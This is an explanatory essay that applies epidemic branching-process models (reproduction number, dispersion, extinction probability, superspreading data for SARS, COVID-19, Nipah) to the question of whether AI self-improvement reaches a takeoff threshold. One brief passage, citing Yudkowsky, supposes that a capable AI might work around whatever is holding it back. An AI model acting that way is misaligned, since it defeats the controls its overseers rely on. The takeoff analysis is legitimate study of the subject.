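# Superspreading and rare breakthroughs: does the average or the exception decide whether AI self-improvement takes off?

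## The reproduction number and the question it leaves open

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. Epidemiologists use it to judge whether a disease will spread or fade. But two diseases can have the same R while one spreads evenly and the other spreads through a few people who each infect dozens. Some economists and AI researchers have recently begun to use a similar number for AI systems that do the research that produces better AI systems. The average may obscure a few rare events there too, and how much those events matter for the future of AI is disputed.

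### Chains of cases

An outbreak starts with one case. That person infects some number of others, perhaps none, and each of those infects some number in turn. Epidemiologists describe the result as a family tree. The new cases that one case directly causes are its offspring. The offspring of the first case make up the first generation, their offspring the second, and so on. R is the mean number of offspring per case. (The textbook symbol R0 is the value in a population where everybody can still catch the disease; plain R covers any conditions, including a half-immune city.)

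The expected number of cases doubles each generation when R is 2, reaching about a thousand in the tenth generation, and halves when R is 0.5. Public-health measures aim to push R below 1, the dividing line between growth and decline. If R is 1 or less, every chain eventually ends, a standard result that appears in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*. The only exception is the artificial scenario in which every case infects exactly one other person.

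When R is above 1, a chain of infections can keep growing, but it can also die out early, because R is an average over many cases and a young chain has only a few. The first person to bring a disease into a town may stay at home for a week and infect nobody, which ends the chain however high R is. Even if infections fall purely at random around an average of two (a Poisson distribution), about 14% of cases infect nobody. A chain with several hundred current cases is fairly safe from dying out by chance, since the lines of infection from all of them would have to end. Most of the risk therefore comes in the first few generations. Epidemiologists call the chance that a chain from a single case eventually dies out the extinction probability.

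That chance depends on how evenly infections are spread across cases, which R leaves out. Suppose there are two groups of ten cases. In the even group, every case infects two people. In the uneven group, one case infects twenty people and the other nine infect nobody. Both groups produce twenty new cases, so R is 2 in both, and a health officer who sees only the totals cannot tell them apart.

Now suppose one traveller carries the disease to a new town, with an equal chance of behaving like any of the ten. If the traveller comes from the even group, the town has two new cases, then four, then eight, and the chain never ends. If the traveller comes from the uneven group, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the chain stops with them and a one-in-ten chance that they infect twenty people. Each of those twenty has a one-in-ten chance of infecting twenty more, so the probability that none of them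 infects anyone is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Over all later generations, the uneven disease has roughly an 8% chance of causing a lasting outbreak, while the even one is certain to cause one.

The two diseases have the same average in every generation. Two generations on, for example, the expected number of new cases is four for both. But the uneven disease never produces exactly four, because a town has either no new cases or a multiple of twenty.

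Real diseases fall between these extremes, and some come close to the uneven one. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, used contact-tracing records for eight diseases and found that the number of people a case infects is often highly skewed. Models that include this skew predict more extinction and rarer but more explosive outbreaks than models built on the average alone. Epidemiologists measure the unevenness with a second number, the dispersion parameter k, which is small when a few cases cause most of the infections.

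Uneven spread cannot sustain a chain of infection whose average is below 1. *Same R0, Different Risk*, a 2026 study of the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA in intensive care units, compares two versions of the same infection. Both have an R of about 0.91, but their dispersion parameters are 1.86 and 1.01, so the second spreads less evenly. Both are certain to die out. In this kind of model, the average determines whether a lasting outbreak is possible, and when the average is above 1, unevenness helps determine how probable one is.

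### Advances in place of cases

Recursive self-improvement, loosely defined, is the process in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. The term has no agreed meaning. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, defines it strictly as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable. The looser definition, which allows for human involvement, is more useful for asking how strongly each improvement contributes to the next.

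Takeoff is the point at which improvements in AI research ability produce further improvements fast enough to keep accelerating without increases in outside inputs such as researchers or computer chips. This is close to what Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The statistician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues argue that even fully automating the research might not cause one, because ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them.

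So there is a threshold where feedback overtakes difficulty. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares it to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and levels off if it leads to fewer than one. (Physicists also call this average k, but it plays the role of R and is unrelated to the dispersion parameter.) *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) borrows the epidemiologists' term to define a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research. This is the boost that a more capable AI gives to research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing, integration and training into the next system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one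 development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fades if it is below 1.

The full analogy pairs the terms like this:

| In an epidemic | In AI research |
|---|---|
| Case | Advance: any single improvement in how AI systems are built or run |
| Infection | One advance directly making another possible |
| Offspring of a case | The further advances that one advance directly makes possible |
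| R, mean offspring per case | Mean number of further advances per advance |
| Superspreader | Breakthrough: an advance whose effect is many times the typical one |
| Case that arrives from elsewhere | Advance that people make without help from the AI systems in the loop |
| Chain dies out | The feedback fizzles, and progress depends on outside input again |
| Lasting outbreak | Takeoff |

In an epidemic with an R of exactly 1, the number of new cases stays flat. AI research with an R of exactly 1 would still grow at a steady exponential rate if each advance improved the systems by a fixed percentage, because a constant stream of percentage gains compounds. With an R above 1, advances would arrive faster and faster, and the growth rate would climb. This fits the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which depends on whether a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the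 computation needed to train a system to a given level) speeds up the arrival of further improvements by more or less than 1%. Growth accelerates if the speedup is more than 1%, is exponential if it is exactly 1%, and slows if it is less, which they call "fizzling out."

Imported cases are the other part of the analogy that needs care. Suppose R is 0.5 and a hundred infected travellers reach a city every week. Each traveller's chain adds one more case on average (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on), so the city settles at about two hundred new cases a week without a self-sustaining outbreak. If more travellers come each week, the number of cases rises too. In AI research, the equivalent of these travellers is the staff and chips added from outside, which have been increasing for years. Progress can therefore be fast, and even accelerate, with R below 1. Burtsev likewise concludes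 from his own equations that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has passed its threshold.

The comparison with epidemics is an analogy, and using it needs justification. A person usually catches a disease from one other person, and contact tracers can often find out who it was. An advance in AI commonly draws on several earlier ones, and deciding which of them "directly made it possible" takes judgement. Cases in the simplest epidemic models also spread independently of one another, whereas a new architecture that every laboratory adopts can change the prospects of all current advances at once. The simple family-tree models, which mathematicians call branching processes, also leave out the growing immunity that slows a real epidemic, a limitation noted in *Heterogeneity matters*. The obvious counterpart in research is that ideas get harder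 to find, which can lower R.

Yudkowsky denied that he was arguing by analogy at all. He was also wary of his own comparison because uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out, while a capable AI might well work around whatever is holding it back. Unlike viruses, researchers, whether human or artificial, choose what to work on.

Burtsev's equations keep the epidemiologists' threshold but leave out chance. They represent gains as smooth quantities rather than as individual advances that might each lead to twenty others or none. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues could show that SARS spread unevenly because they had records of who infected whom. The most important gap is the lack of evidence on whether advances in AI research vary anywhere near as much in how many further advances they lead to, which no theorem about epidemics can settle.

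### Whether, and when

If AI research does have superspreaders, these rare breakthroughs might decide whether takeoff happens at all, or only when it happens and how abruptly. The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, a historian would find a famous breakthrough near the start of the acceleration. The breakthrough decided whether takeoff happened only if takeoff would never have come without it, even years later or more gradually.

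The Chicago pile shows that the multiplication number alone doesn't determine how fast a chain reaction grows. The pile's number was 1.0006, just above the threshold for growth, and its neutron count doubled about every two minutes until the physicist Enrico Fermi's team shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge with a delay, and without them the number would have been 0.9946. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The multiplication number would have been the same, but each generation would have been much shorter.

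Burtsev's model has the same feature. When research moves fast enough, the wait for each new system limits growth, and a small gain multiplies by R once per development cycle. If R is 1.5, the gain grows 2.25-fold in a year with a six-month cycle and about fivefold with a three-month cycle. Close to the threshold, growth is so slow at first that an observer could mistake it for ordinary progress.

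Breakthroughs in this model are sudden jumps. Burtsev assumes that progress within one research paradigm gets harder as it nears a limit, and that a discovery can move the limit outward. In his simplest version, R is proportional to the room left before the limit, so a discovery that doubles the room doubles R. The effect on the loop depends on where the average stood when the discovery arrived. If R was 0.8, it rises to 1.6 and the loop starts to amplify itself. If R was already 1.2, the same discovery raises it to 2.4, and a process already under way becomes faster and lasts longer.

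In one of Burtsev's runs, R rises slightly above 1 and then falls back as progress gets harder. Even so, AI reaches his proxy for human-like general ability after about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. He chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates, but the run is a reason not to assume that takeoff will continue once it starts.

There are two views of how much breakthroughs matter. On the first, takeoff depends on the average return to research. If a given increase in research effort yields enough progress, even as ideas get harder to find, takeoff follows, however that progress is divided between large and small advances. On the second, ordinary improvements cannot get the self-improvement loop past the threshold, or cannot keep it there, so takeoff depends on a few transformative ideas that may not turn up.

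Most of the formal work takes the first approach. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) say that their analysis does not depend on sudden jumps in capability and rests on "business as usual" improvements feeding back into themselves. This modeling choice leaves open how often jumps occur. The two views are also partly compatible, since someone can think the average determines whether takeoff happens and still expect its timing to depend on one or two unpredictable discoveries.

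## How unequal spreading changes the chance that an outbreak takes hold

Testing whether exceptions matter more than the average requires a model in which the unevenness can change while the average stays the same. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues built one for infectious diseases in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, and Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz (2006) explained the reasoning more fully in *Moving beyond averages*. Their model determines how many people someone infects in two steps, accounting first for that person's situation and then for luck.

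### Situation, then luck

Each case first gets its own expected number of infections, written ν (nu). A bus driver who keeps working with a bad cough might have a ν of 8, while someone who lives alone and stays in bed might have a ν of 0.1. ν reflects everything that affects how far the person spreads the disease, including their job, how much virus they shed and how soon a doctor recognises what they have. It depends on the circumstances as much as on the person. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* (Althouse, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an infected person who walks into a room of 100 people and could infect all of them if everyone is susceptible, but nobody if everyone is immune.

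Earlier models usually handled such differences by dividing the population into groups, such as hospital staff and everyone else, with a transmission rate for each pair of groups. Ten groups can require a hundred rates. The method also fails if nobody can tell in advance who belongs in which group, and the superspreaders of the 2003 SARS epidemic shared no obvious features. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues therefore treated ν as a continuous quantity that follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. Its mean is R, and its shape depends on the dispersion parameter k. The variance is R²/k, so a smaller k means larger differences between cases.

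The number of people someone infects also depends on chance. The model draws it from a Poisson distribution with a mean of ν, so about 5% of people with a ν of 3 infect nobody.

Together, the two steps produce a negative binomial distribution for Z, the number of offspring of a case. Its mean is R and its variance is

R + R²/k

In this sum, R is the variance due to luck, and R²/k is the variance due to differences between cases. If R is 2 and k is 0.1, luck adds 2 to the variance and the differences add 40.

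When k is infinite, the differences disappear. Every case has the same ν, and Z follows a plain Poisson distribution.

When k is 1, ν follows an exponential distribution and Z a geometric one. Many conventional epidemic models implicitly assume this, because they give everyone the same transmission rate and the same chance of recovering each day. Some people then stay infectious much longer than others by chance. The most infectious fifth of cases account for about 52% of expected infections, whatever R is.

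As k approaches 0, nearly all cases have a ν close to zero, and a few have a very large one. When k is 0.1, roughly the value that *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* gives for COVID-19, the most infectious fifth of cases account for about 95% of expected infections. If R is 2, half of all cases have a ν below about 0.012, even though the mean is 2.

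The model also makes it possible to define superspreading without a subjective judgment of how many infections is a lot. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues call a case a superspreader when it infects more people than 99% of cases would if only luck made them differ. When R is 2, that means infecting seven or more people. Luck alone would produce about one such case in 220. With the same R and a k of 0.1, about 9% of cases are superspreaders, and they cause nearly 80% of infections.

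### The extinction equation

Let q be the extinction probability. If the first case infects three people, the chain dies out only if all three of their lines die out. Each of the three starts a new chain, just as the first case did, so each line dies out with probability q. The chance that all three lines die out is q × q × q.

In general, a case with Z offspring has a chain that dies out with probability q^Z, which is 1 if Z is 0. Averaging q^Z over all the values that Z can take must give the extinction probability of the first case, which is q again. So q has to satisfy

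q = average of q^Z

The gamma and Poisson steps turn this into a formula. Each person a case infects starts a lasting outbreak with probability 1 − q, so for a case with known ν, the number who do so follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν(1 − q). The chance that none do is e^(−ν(1 − q)).

The remaining step is to average this over the gamma distribution, whose curve is proportional to ν^(k − 1) × e^(−kν/R). Multiplying the curve by e^(−ν(1 − q)) makes its exponential part fall off at a rate of k/R + 1 − q instead of k/R, which shrinks the area under it by a factor of (k/R)^k / (k/R + 1 − q)^k. This simplifies to

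q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

Setting q to 0 on the right side gives the share of cases that infect nobody, (1 + R/k)^(−k). As k approaches infinity, the right side becomes e^(−R(1 − q)), the version for a Poisson distribution.

The equation always has q = 1 as a solution, and when R is above 1 it also has a smaller one. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* states that the extinction probability is the smallest solution that isn't negative. This follows from working through the chain one generation at a time. Putting q = 0 into the right side gives the chance that the first generation is empty, putting that answer back in gives the chance that the second is empty, and so on. When R is 2 and k is 0.1, the results are 74%, 83%, 86% and 88%, and they level off at 89%. The results can only rise and can't pass a solution, so they level off at the smaller one, not at 1.

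The table gives the results for an R of 2:

| k | Variance of Z | Cases that infect nobody | Chain dies out | Chain survives | Introductions for at least an even chance of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (Poisson) | 2 | 14% | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 45% | 64% | 36% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 74% | 89% | 11% | 6 |

All four diseases have the same average, but the one that spreads most evenly is about seven times as likely as the one that spreads least evenly to start a lasting outbreak from a single case. When k is 1, the extinction probability is 1/R.

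The last column counts separate arrivals of the disease, each starting its own chain. At a k of 0.1, the chance that six chains all die out is 0.89^6, or almost exactly half. The average number of arrivals needed for a chain to take hold is higher, about nine, because the wait is sometimes very long. In a city where infected travellers keep arriving, a low survival chance for each chain may therefore delay an outbreak more than it prevents one.

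### Why bursts waste infections

Unevenness makes extinction more likely partly because more cases infect nobody. At a k of 0.1, 74% of chains end with the first case. The other reason is that a very large burst contains more infections than the chain needs to survive.

If each new infection has an 11% chance of starting a chain that lasts, a case that infects 20 people starts a lasting outbreak about 90% of the time, and one that infects 40 does so 99% of the time. Infecting 400 people instead of 40 raises the average a lot but barely changes the chance that the outbreak lasts. If two diseases have the same R, the one with more of its infections in huge bursts has fewer infections from ordinary cases, which could have kept other chains going.

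One useful measure of this effect is the R at which a disease with Poisson spread would have the same chance of survival. For a disease with an R of 2 and a k of 0.1, that R is 1.06. With the same k and an R of 10, the disease would survive about 29% of the time, the same as a Poisson disease with an R of 1.18. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that, however high R is, extinction becomes nearly certain as k approaches 0.

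Simulations closely match the equation. Althouse and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated outbreaks with an R of 2.6 and a k of 0.16, and another 10,000 with the same R and Poisson spread. The first case infected nobody in 63% of the uneven outbreaks and 7% of the Poisson ones, as the formula predicts. Transmission failed to take hold, with fewer than ten infections in all, in 77% of the uneven outbreaks and 11% of the Poisson ones. The extinction equation gives 79% and just under 10%. Small gaps are expected because the simulations ran for only six generations, while the equation covers all later ones too.

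The equation is useful only if real outbreaks follow a negative binomial distribution closely enough. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues tested this on outbreaks for which they had a complete list of how many people each case infected. They calculated the extinction probability once from the negative binomial curve they had fitted and once from the raw proportions in the list. The results were almost identical, and a straight line through them had a slope of 0.999. Some of these lists cover only a few dozen cases, which is too few to show how often the very largest bursts happen. That matters less for extinction than for other purposes, because a burst of 400 cases is hardly less likely to die out than a burst of 40.

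### Why the threshold stays at 1

The threshold doesn't depend on k because the average number of cases in generation n is always R^n. If R is 0.9, the fiftieth generation has an average of about 0.005 cases. The chance that it has any cases can't be higher than that average, because a generation that isn't empty has at least one case. So at least about 99.5% of chains have ended by then. A disease with an R of 0.9 can cause large bursts if k is small enough, but every one eventually dies out.

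When R is only just above 1, a lasting outbreak is possible but unlikely. To estimate how unlikely, let s = 1 − q be the survival probability. If a case has Z offspring, the chance that at least one starts a surviving line is roughly Z × s. This double-counts outcomes in which two lines both survive, so we subtract s² for each pair of offspring. A case with 20 offspring has 190 pairs, and a case with one has none.

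Averaging over all cases gives

s ≈ R × s − (average number of pairs) × s²

The number of pairs among Z offspring is Z(Z − 1)/2. Writing E[...] for an average and solving for s gives

s ≈ 2(R − 1) / E[Z(Z − 1)]

The numerator depends only on the average, R, and is positive only if R is above 1. Unevenness appears only in the denominator, so it can make the survival chance very small but not zero, and it can't make the chance positive when R is 1 or less.

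In the gamma-Poisson model, E[Z(Z − 1)] is R²(1 + 1/k). That makes it easy to compare the rule with exact solutions of the extinction equation, here with an R of 1.1:

| k | Exact survival | Near-threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (Poisson) | 17.6% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The rule's estimates are a little low each time. The rule also implies that, close to the threshold, a disease with dispersion k has about k/(k + 1) times the survival chance of a Poisson disease with the same R, or one-eleventh for a k of 0.1. At an R of 1.1, a disease with a k of 0.1 needs 41 separate introductions for an even chance of a lasting outbreak, compared with four for the Poisson disease.

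The approximation quickly becomes inaccurate as R rises. At an R of 2, it gives a survival chance of 50% instead of 80% for the Poisson disease, and 4.5% instead of 11% for the disease with a k of 0.1.

If the reproduction number of AI research rises gradually as systems improve, it will pass through this region first. A single advance would then have a poor chance of starting a lasting chain, particularly if some advances lead to far more follow-on advances than others, as cases do in superspreading diseases. But many advances are under way at once, and each is another chance to start a chain.

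### Haldane's mutation

Geneticists had the near-threshold rule long before epidemiologists needed it. A new beneficial mutation starts in one individual, and like a disease it can disappear by bad luck before it becomes common. Ronald Fisher treated the problem in 1922. As *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains, he realised that while a mutation is rare, one can study its carriers separately from the rest of the population. They behave like a chain of cases with an average of m successful offspring each, and the mutation's advantage is s = m − 1. (Geneticists use s for this advantage, which corresponds to R − 1 here, and not for survival.)

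In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane worked out that if the number of offspring per carrier follows a Poisson distribution, a new beneficial mutation survives with a probability of about twice its advantage. So a mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading, and is otherwise lost by accident.

Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, gives a more precise version of Haldane's rule for Poisson offspring, 2s − (8/3)s². For an advantage s of 0.1, equivalent to an R of 1.1, this gives a survival probability of 17.3%. Haldane's rule gives 20%, and the exact answer is 17.6%.

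Later work extended the rule to other distributions. According to *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, the survival probability for a small advantage s is 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. This matches the rule above, because E[Z(Z − 1)] equals the variance when R is 1 and is close to it when R is slightly higher. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2020) traces the derivation from Haldane through the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in 1938 to several proofs in the 1980s and 1990s.

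In the genetic version of the problem, Bürger derived an upper limit on how many generations it takes for a chain's chance of survival to fall to within a tenth of its final value. With Poisson offspring, the limit is one generation at an R of 2 and 23 generations at an R of 1.1. A chain close to the threshold may therefore still die out after surviving ten generations.

### Two ways to lower the average

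Disease control gives a practical example of how outbreaks with the same R can have different chances of surviving. Suppose a disease has an R of 2 and a k of 0.5, so a single case starts a lasting outbreak 36% of the time. Health officers can prevent a quarter of all transmission.

Health officials could ask everyone to wear masks, which makes each case a quarter less infectious. R falls from 2 to 1.5, but the dispersion k stays at 0.5 because masks cut the chance of infecting each contact by the same proportion. The chance that the outbreak survives falls to 23%. If officials instead find a random quarter of cases and isolate them completely, R also falls to 1.5, but this chance falls to 17%, because isolation makes the spread more uneven by adding cases that infect nobody.

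The 17% is exactly three-quarters of the 23% because the first case escapes isolation three-quarters of the time. When that happens, the outbreak is as likely to take hold as it is with masks. After the first case, preventing a quarter of infections has the same effect on the chance of an outbreak as letting them happen and stopping those people from infecting anyone else.

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found that isolating individuals is generally more likely to stop an outbreak than a population-wide measure with the same effect on R. But to guarantee that every outbreak ends, either measure must prevent the same share of transmission, 1 − 1/R, which is half in this example.

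The comparisons so far are between diseases with the same R, but superspreaders contribute to R, and removing them lowers it. Althouse and colleagues calculated what would happen to a disease with an R of 3 if health officers could stop anyone from infecting more than about ten people. R would fall to 2.06 if the measure worked half the time, and to 1.09, barely above the threshold, if it always worked. Unevenness doesn't change the threshold, but when spreading is very uneven, exceptional cases account for most of R and so can determine whether a disease reaches the threshold.

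This means the average return to AI research could decide whether takeoff happens, even if that average depends mostly on breakthroughs.

### What the model assumes

The extinction equation uses one factor of q for each offspring, which is correct only if their lines die out independently. Two infected people in the same household may run out of the same relatives to infect, and a lockdown cuts everyone's ν at once. *Haldane's asymptotics for supercritical branching processes in an iid random environment* (2021) shows that the near-threshold rule still holds when shared conditions vary at random from one generation to the next, except in a narrow region where growth turns into decline.

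The equation also assumes that every new case has the same q as the first, so someone infected by a superspreader is no more likely than anyone else to be a superspreader. This assumption is doubtful for real diseases if infectiousness depends on how many people someone meets, because sociable people tend both to catch the disease and to know other sociable people. If superspreaders mostly infected other superspreaders, the simple average over all cases would no longer determine the threshold. An analogous pattern in research would be a breakthrough that makes further breakthroughs more likely.

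The model leaves out growing immunity, but this matters little in the early generations, when most extinctions happen. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* (de Silva, Ferguson and Fraser, 2012) uses the same offspring model to simulate the early spread of pandemic influenza.

The gamma distribution was chosen for convenience. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues compared the negative binomial with the Poisson and geometric distributions, which are both special cases of it, and acknowledged that they had not tested it against other two-parameter distributions. In a gamma distribution, the probability of extreme values falls exponentially with their size. If the number of advances that each advance makes possible has a fat tail, the probability falls only as a power of size, and the average number of pairs can be infinite even though R is finite. The near-threshold rule then wrongly gives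 a survival chance of zero. The threshold is still at R = 1, but above it the true chance rises from zero more slowly than in proportion to R − 1.

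## Bursts, quiet spells and what outbreak data show

When R is 2, the average number of cases per chain doubles every generation, whatever the value of k, and reaches 32 by the fifth. Almost all of those cases belong to chains that will never die out, so the average size of a lasting chain in that generation is roughly 32 divided by the survival probability. That is about 40 cases if offspring follow a Poisson distribution. If k is 0.1, only 11% of chains last, and they average about 290 cases.

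| Generation | Average of all chains | Lasting chains, Poisson | Lasting chains, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 34 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 | 145 |
| 5 | 32 | 40 | 292 |

The uneven disease gains most of its lead in the first generation. When k is 0.1, the first case of a lasting chain infects about 14 people on average, because a chain that starts with one or two infections usually ends soon. Growth then slows to 2.5-fold in the second generation and is close to doubling from the third. The uneven disease stays almost three generations ahead of a Poisson disease with the same R.

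An epidemiologist who measured R in the first generation of outbreaks that took hold would therefore get 14 instead of 2. A historian who studied only successful lines of research could make the same mistake.

Small outbreaks of a disease that spreads unevenly also go through quiet spells. Suppose a town has five cases, with an R of 2 and a k of 0.1. On average they will cause ten new cases, but there is a 50% chance of fewer than five and a 22% chance of none. If the number of people each case infects followed a Poisson distribution, the chance of fewer than five would be 3%. Case numbers can dwindle for a generation or two before somebody sets off a burst, so a lull in a small outbreak is poor evidence that R has fallen below 1.

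### Bursts below the threshold

A burst is also poor evidence that R is above 1. If R is 0.8, every chain eventually ends. The first case starts 0.8 new chains on average, and each of these has the same expected size as the whole chain. The expected total size S therefore satisfies S = 1 + 0.8S, which gives 5 cases for any k.

The variance of a chain's total size is the variance of the offspring number divided by (1 − R)³. With Poisson offspring and an R of 0.8, that is 0.8/0.008, or 100, so the standard deviation is 10. With a k of 0.1 and the same R, the offspring variance is 7.2 and the standard deviation of the total size is 30. About 80% of the chains with a k of 0.1 consist of a single case, compared with 45% of the Poisson chains. Chains that get past the first case reach 21 cases on average when k is 0.1, compared with 8 for Poisson chains.

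Nipah virus, which people in Bangladesh and India catch from fruit bats, often by drinking raw date palm sap, follows this pattern closely. *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026* (Kim, Mogasale and colleagues, 2026) reviews 67 outbreaks with 323 cases. Forty of the outbreaks were single cases. Only 21 included person-to-person spread, and 17 of those ended after one generation. But a 2001 outbreak in Siliguri, India, reached 67 cases, and a 2004 outbreak in Faridpur, Bangladesh, lasted four generations after the first case.

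Kim and colleagues fitted a model in which each outbreak has its own R and all share one k. They estimated R at 0.43 for a typical outbreak (95% interval 0.26 to 0.75) and k at 0.04 (0.03 to 0.06). With those values, about 91% of cases infect nobody. Ten of the outbreaks began in 2025 or January 2026, and nine of these were single cases. Ten outbreaks are too few to estimate k separately, so the estimate describes the whole period since 2001.

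If progress in AI research is similarly uneven, a sudden run of linked advances would not by itself show that the loop has passed its threshold.

### Measuring the unevenness

Epidemiologists estimate k from several kinds of data. Most directly, they fit a negative binomial distribution to contact-tracing data on how many people each case infected. If they know only the size of each cluster, they find the values of R and k that make those sizes most likely. Daily case counts can also be enough, as *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* shows for two COVID-19 outbreaks in New Zealand.

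In *Comparisons of statistical distributions for cluster sizes in a developing pandemic*, Faddy and Pettitt (2022) quote the SARS and MERS estimates in the table below. In *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*, Kremer, Torneri and colleagues (2021) collected the table's COVID-19 estimates from places other than New Zealand.

| Outbreak | Data | k (95% interval) |
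|---|---|---|
| Nipah, Bangladesh and India | Traced links between cases | 0.04 (0.03–0.06) |
| COVID-19 outside China, early 2020 | Outbreak sizes | 0.1 (0.05–0.2) |
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | Contact tracing | 0.16 (0.11–0.64, a 90% interval) |
| MERS, worldwide | Cluster sizes | 0.26 (0.09–1.24) |
| COVID-19, Hunan, China | Contact tracing | 0.3 |
| COVID-19, New Zealand, 2020 | Daily case counts | 0.32 (0.11–0.57) |
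| COVID-19, New Zealand, 2021 | Daily case counts | 0.41 (0.17–0.70) |
| COVID-19, Hong Kong | Contact tracing | 0.43 (0.29–0.67) |
| COVID-19, two Indian states | Contact tracing | 0.51 (0.49–0.52) |

All of these values are well below 1, but the COVID-19 estimates differ fivefold. At an R of 2, a single case has an 11% chance of starting a lasting outbreak under the lowest estimate and a 36% chance under the highest. Part of the gap comes from the methods. The estimate of 0.1 fixes R at 2.5, so its interval ignores uncertainty about R, as Faddy and Pettitt point out.

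Part of the gap may be real, because k depends on circumstances as well as on the virus. In *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, Nielsen, Eilersen and colleagues (2022) simulated two variants with the same average infectiousness but k values of 0.1 and 0.2. The more even variant (k = 0.2) spread much faster while a lockdown limited people to about ten contacts, but its advantage vanished once the lockdown ended.

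Someone infectious enough to infect 40 people can infect at most ten if they meet only ten. If everyone has exactly ten contacts, a disease that would otherwise have an R of 3 has an R of about 1.3 with a k of 0.1, and about 1.7 with a k of 0.2. The more uneven infectiousness is, the more a limit on contacts lowers the average. A shortage of people or chips to follow up a breakthrough could have the same effect in research.

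Reports on superspreading often give the share of cases that cause 80% of infections. For COVID-19, Kremer and colleagues put it at about 10% outside China, 15% in Hunan, and 19% in Hong Kong and in the Indian data. This share depends on R as well as on k, which makes it easy to misread. In Rwanda, where R was about 0.26, they found that 14% of cases caused 80% of infections, but with so few infections the share would be only about 18% even with Poisson spread. When they ranked cases by expected infections, which removes the effect of luck, the Rwandan share rose to 32%. On that measure Hong Kong, at 29%, was slightly more uneven.

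### What contact tracers miss

Contact tracers miss some infections, and the effect on k depends on which ones. If they miss each infection with the same probability, the measured R falls but k stays the same. If they instead miss all the infections that certain cases caused, they record those cases as having infected nobody, which makes the spread look more uneven than it was.

In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, Taube, Miller and Drake (2022) tested how much this matters. They collected 382 published diagrams of who infected whom, covering 16 diseases, and analysed the 39 that had at least 20 cases and two generations of spread. They first treated every diagram as complete, which gave a median k of 0.06 for SARS, 0.14 for COVID-19 and 0.24 for MERS.

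Then they assumed the opposite, that every case at the end of a branch had infected people whom nobody traced, and left those cases out. Estimates of k rose about tenfold. The median for SARS went from 0.06 to 0.87, and MERS, Ebola and influenza no longer looked overdispersed. But this also excludes people who really infected nobody. Both assumptions are extreme, so the true values should lie in between.

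Other errors make spread look more uneven. Investigators may attribute a case with an unclear source to a known superspreader. They are also more likely to notice a cluster than an isolated case, and more likely to publish a diagram of it. Taube and colleagues excluded nearly 100 reports that did not identify a single source for each infection, so their collection isn't a random sample.

Isolated cases missing from the data have the opposite effect. Bangladesh has officially counted 348 Nipah cases, but Kim and colleagues had data on 211. If most of the other 137 infected nobody, the true k is probably even lower than 0.04.

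Taube and colleagues also tested the extinction equation's assumption that people infected by a superspreader are no more likely than anyone else to become one. Eighteen of their diagrams had at least two superspreaders, and in 12 of these, superspreaders infected one another more often than chance would predict. They call this preliminary support for the idea that superspreaders create superspreaders. The finding depends on treating the diagrams as complete, because only four had enough superspreaders for the test when the researchers left out the ends of the branches.

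### The dispute over fat tails

All the k values above come from fitting a negative binomial distribution, whose tail is not fat. If burst sizes instead have a fat tail with exponent α, doubling the size of a very large burst divides its probability by 2^α. A burst of 200 is then about half as likely as a burst of 100 when α is 1.1, and one-sixteenth as likely when α is 4.

The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less. When the variance is infinite, the variance measured in a sample tends to keep growing as cases are added, because an occasional record burst outweighs all the earlier ones. No real disease has infinite variance, because nobody can infect more people than exist, but the idea is still useful if the upper limit is far above the sizes seen so far.

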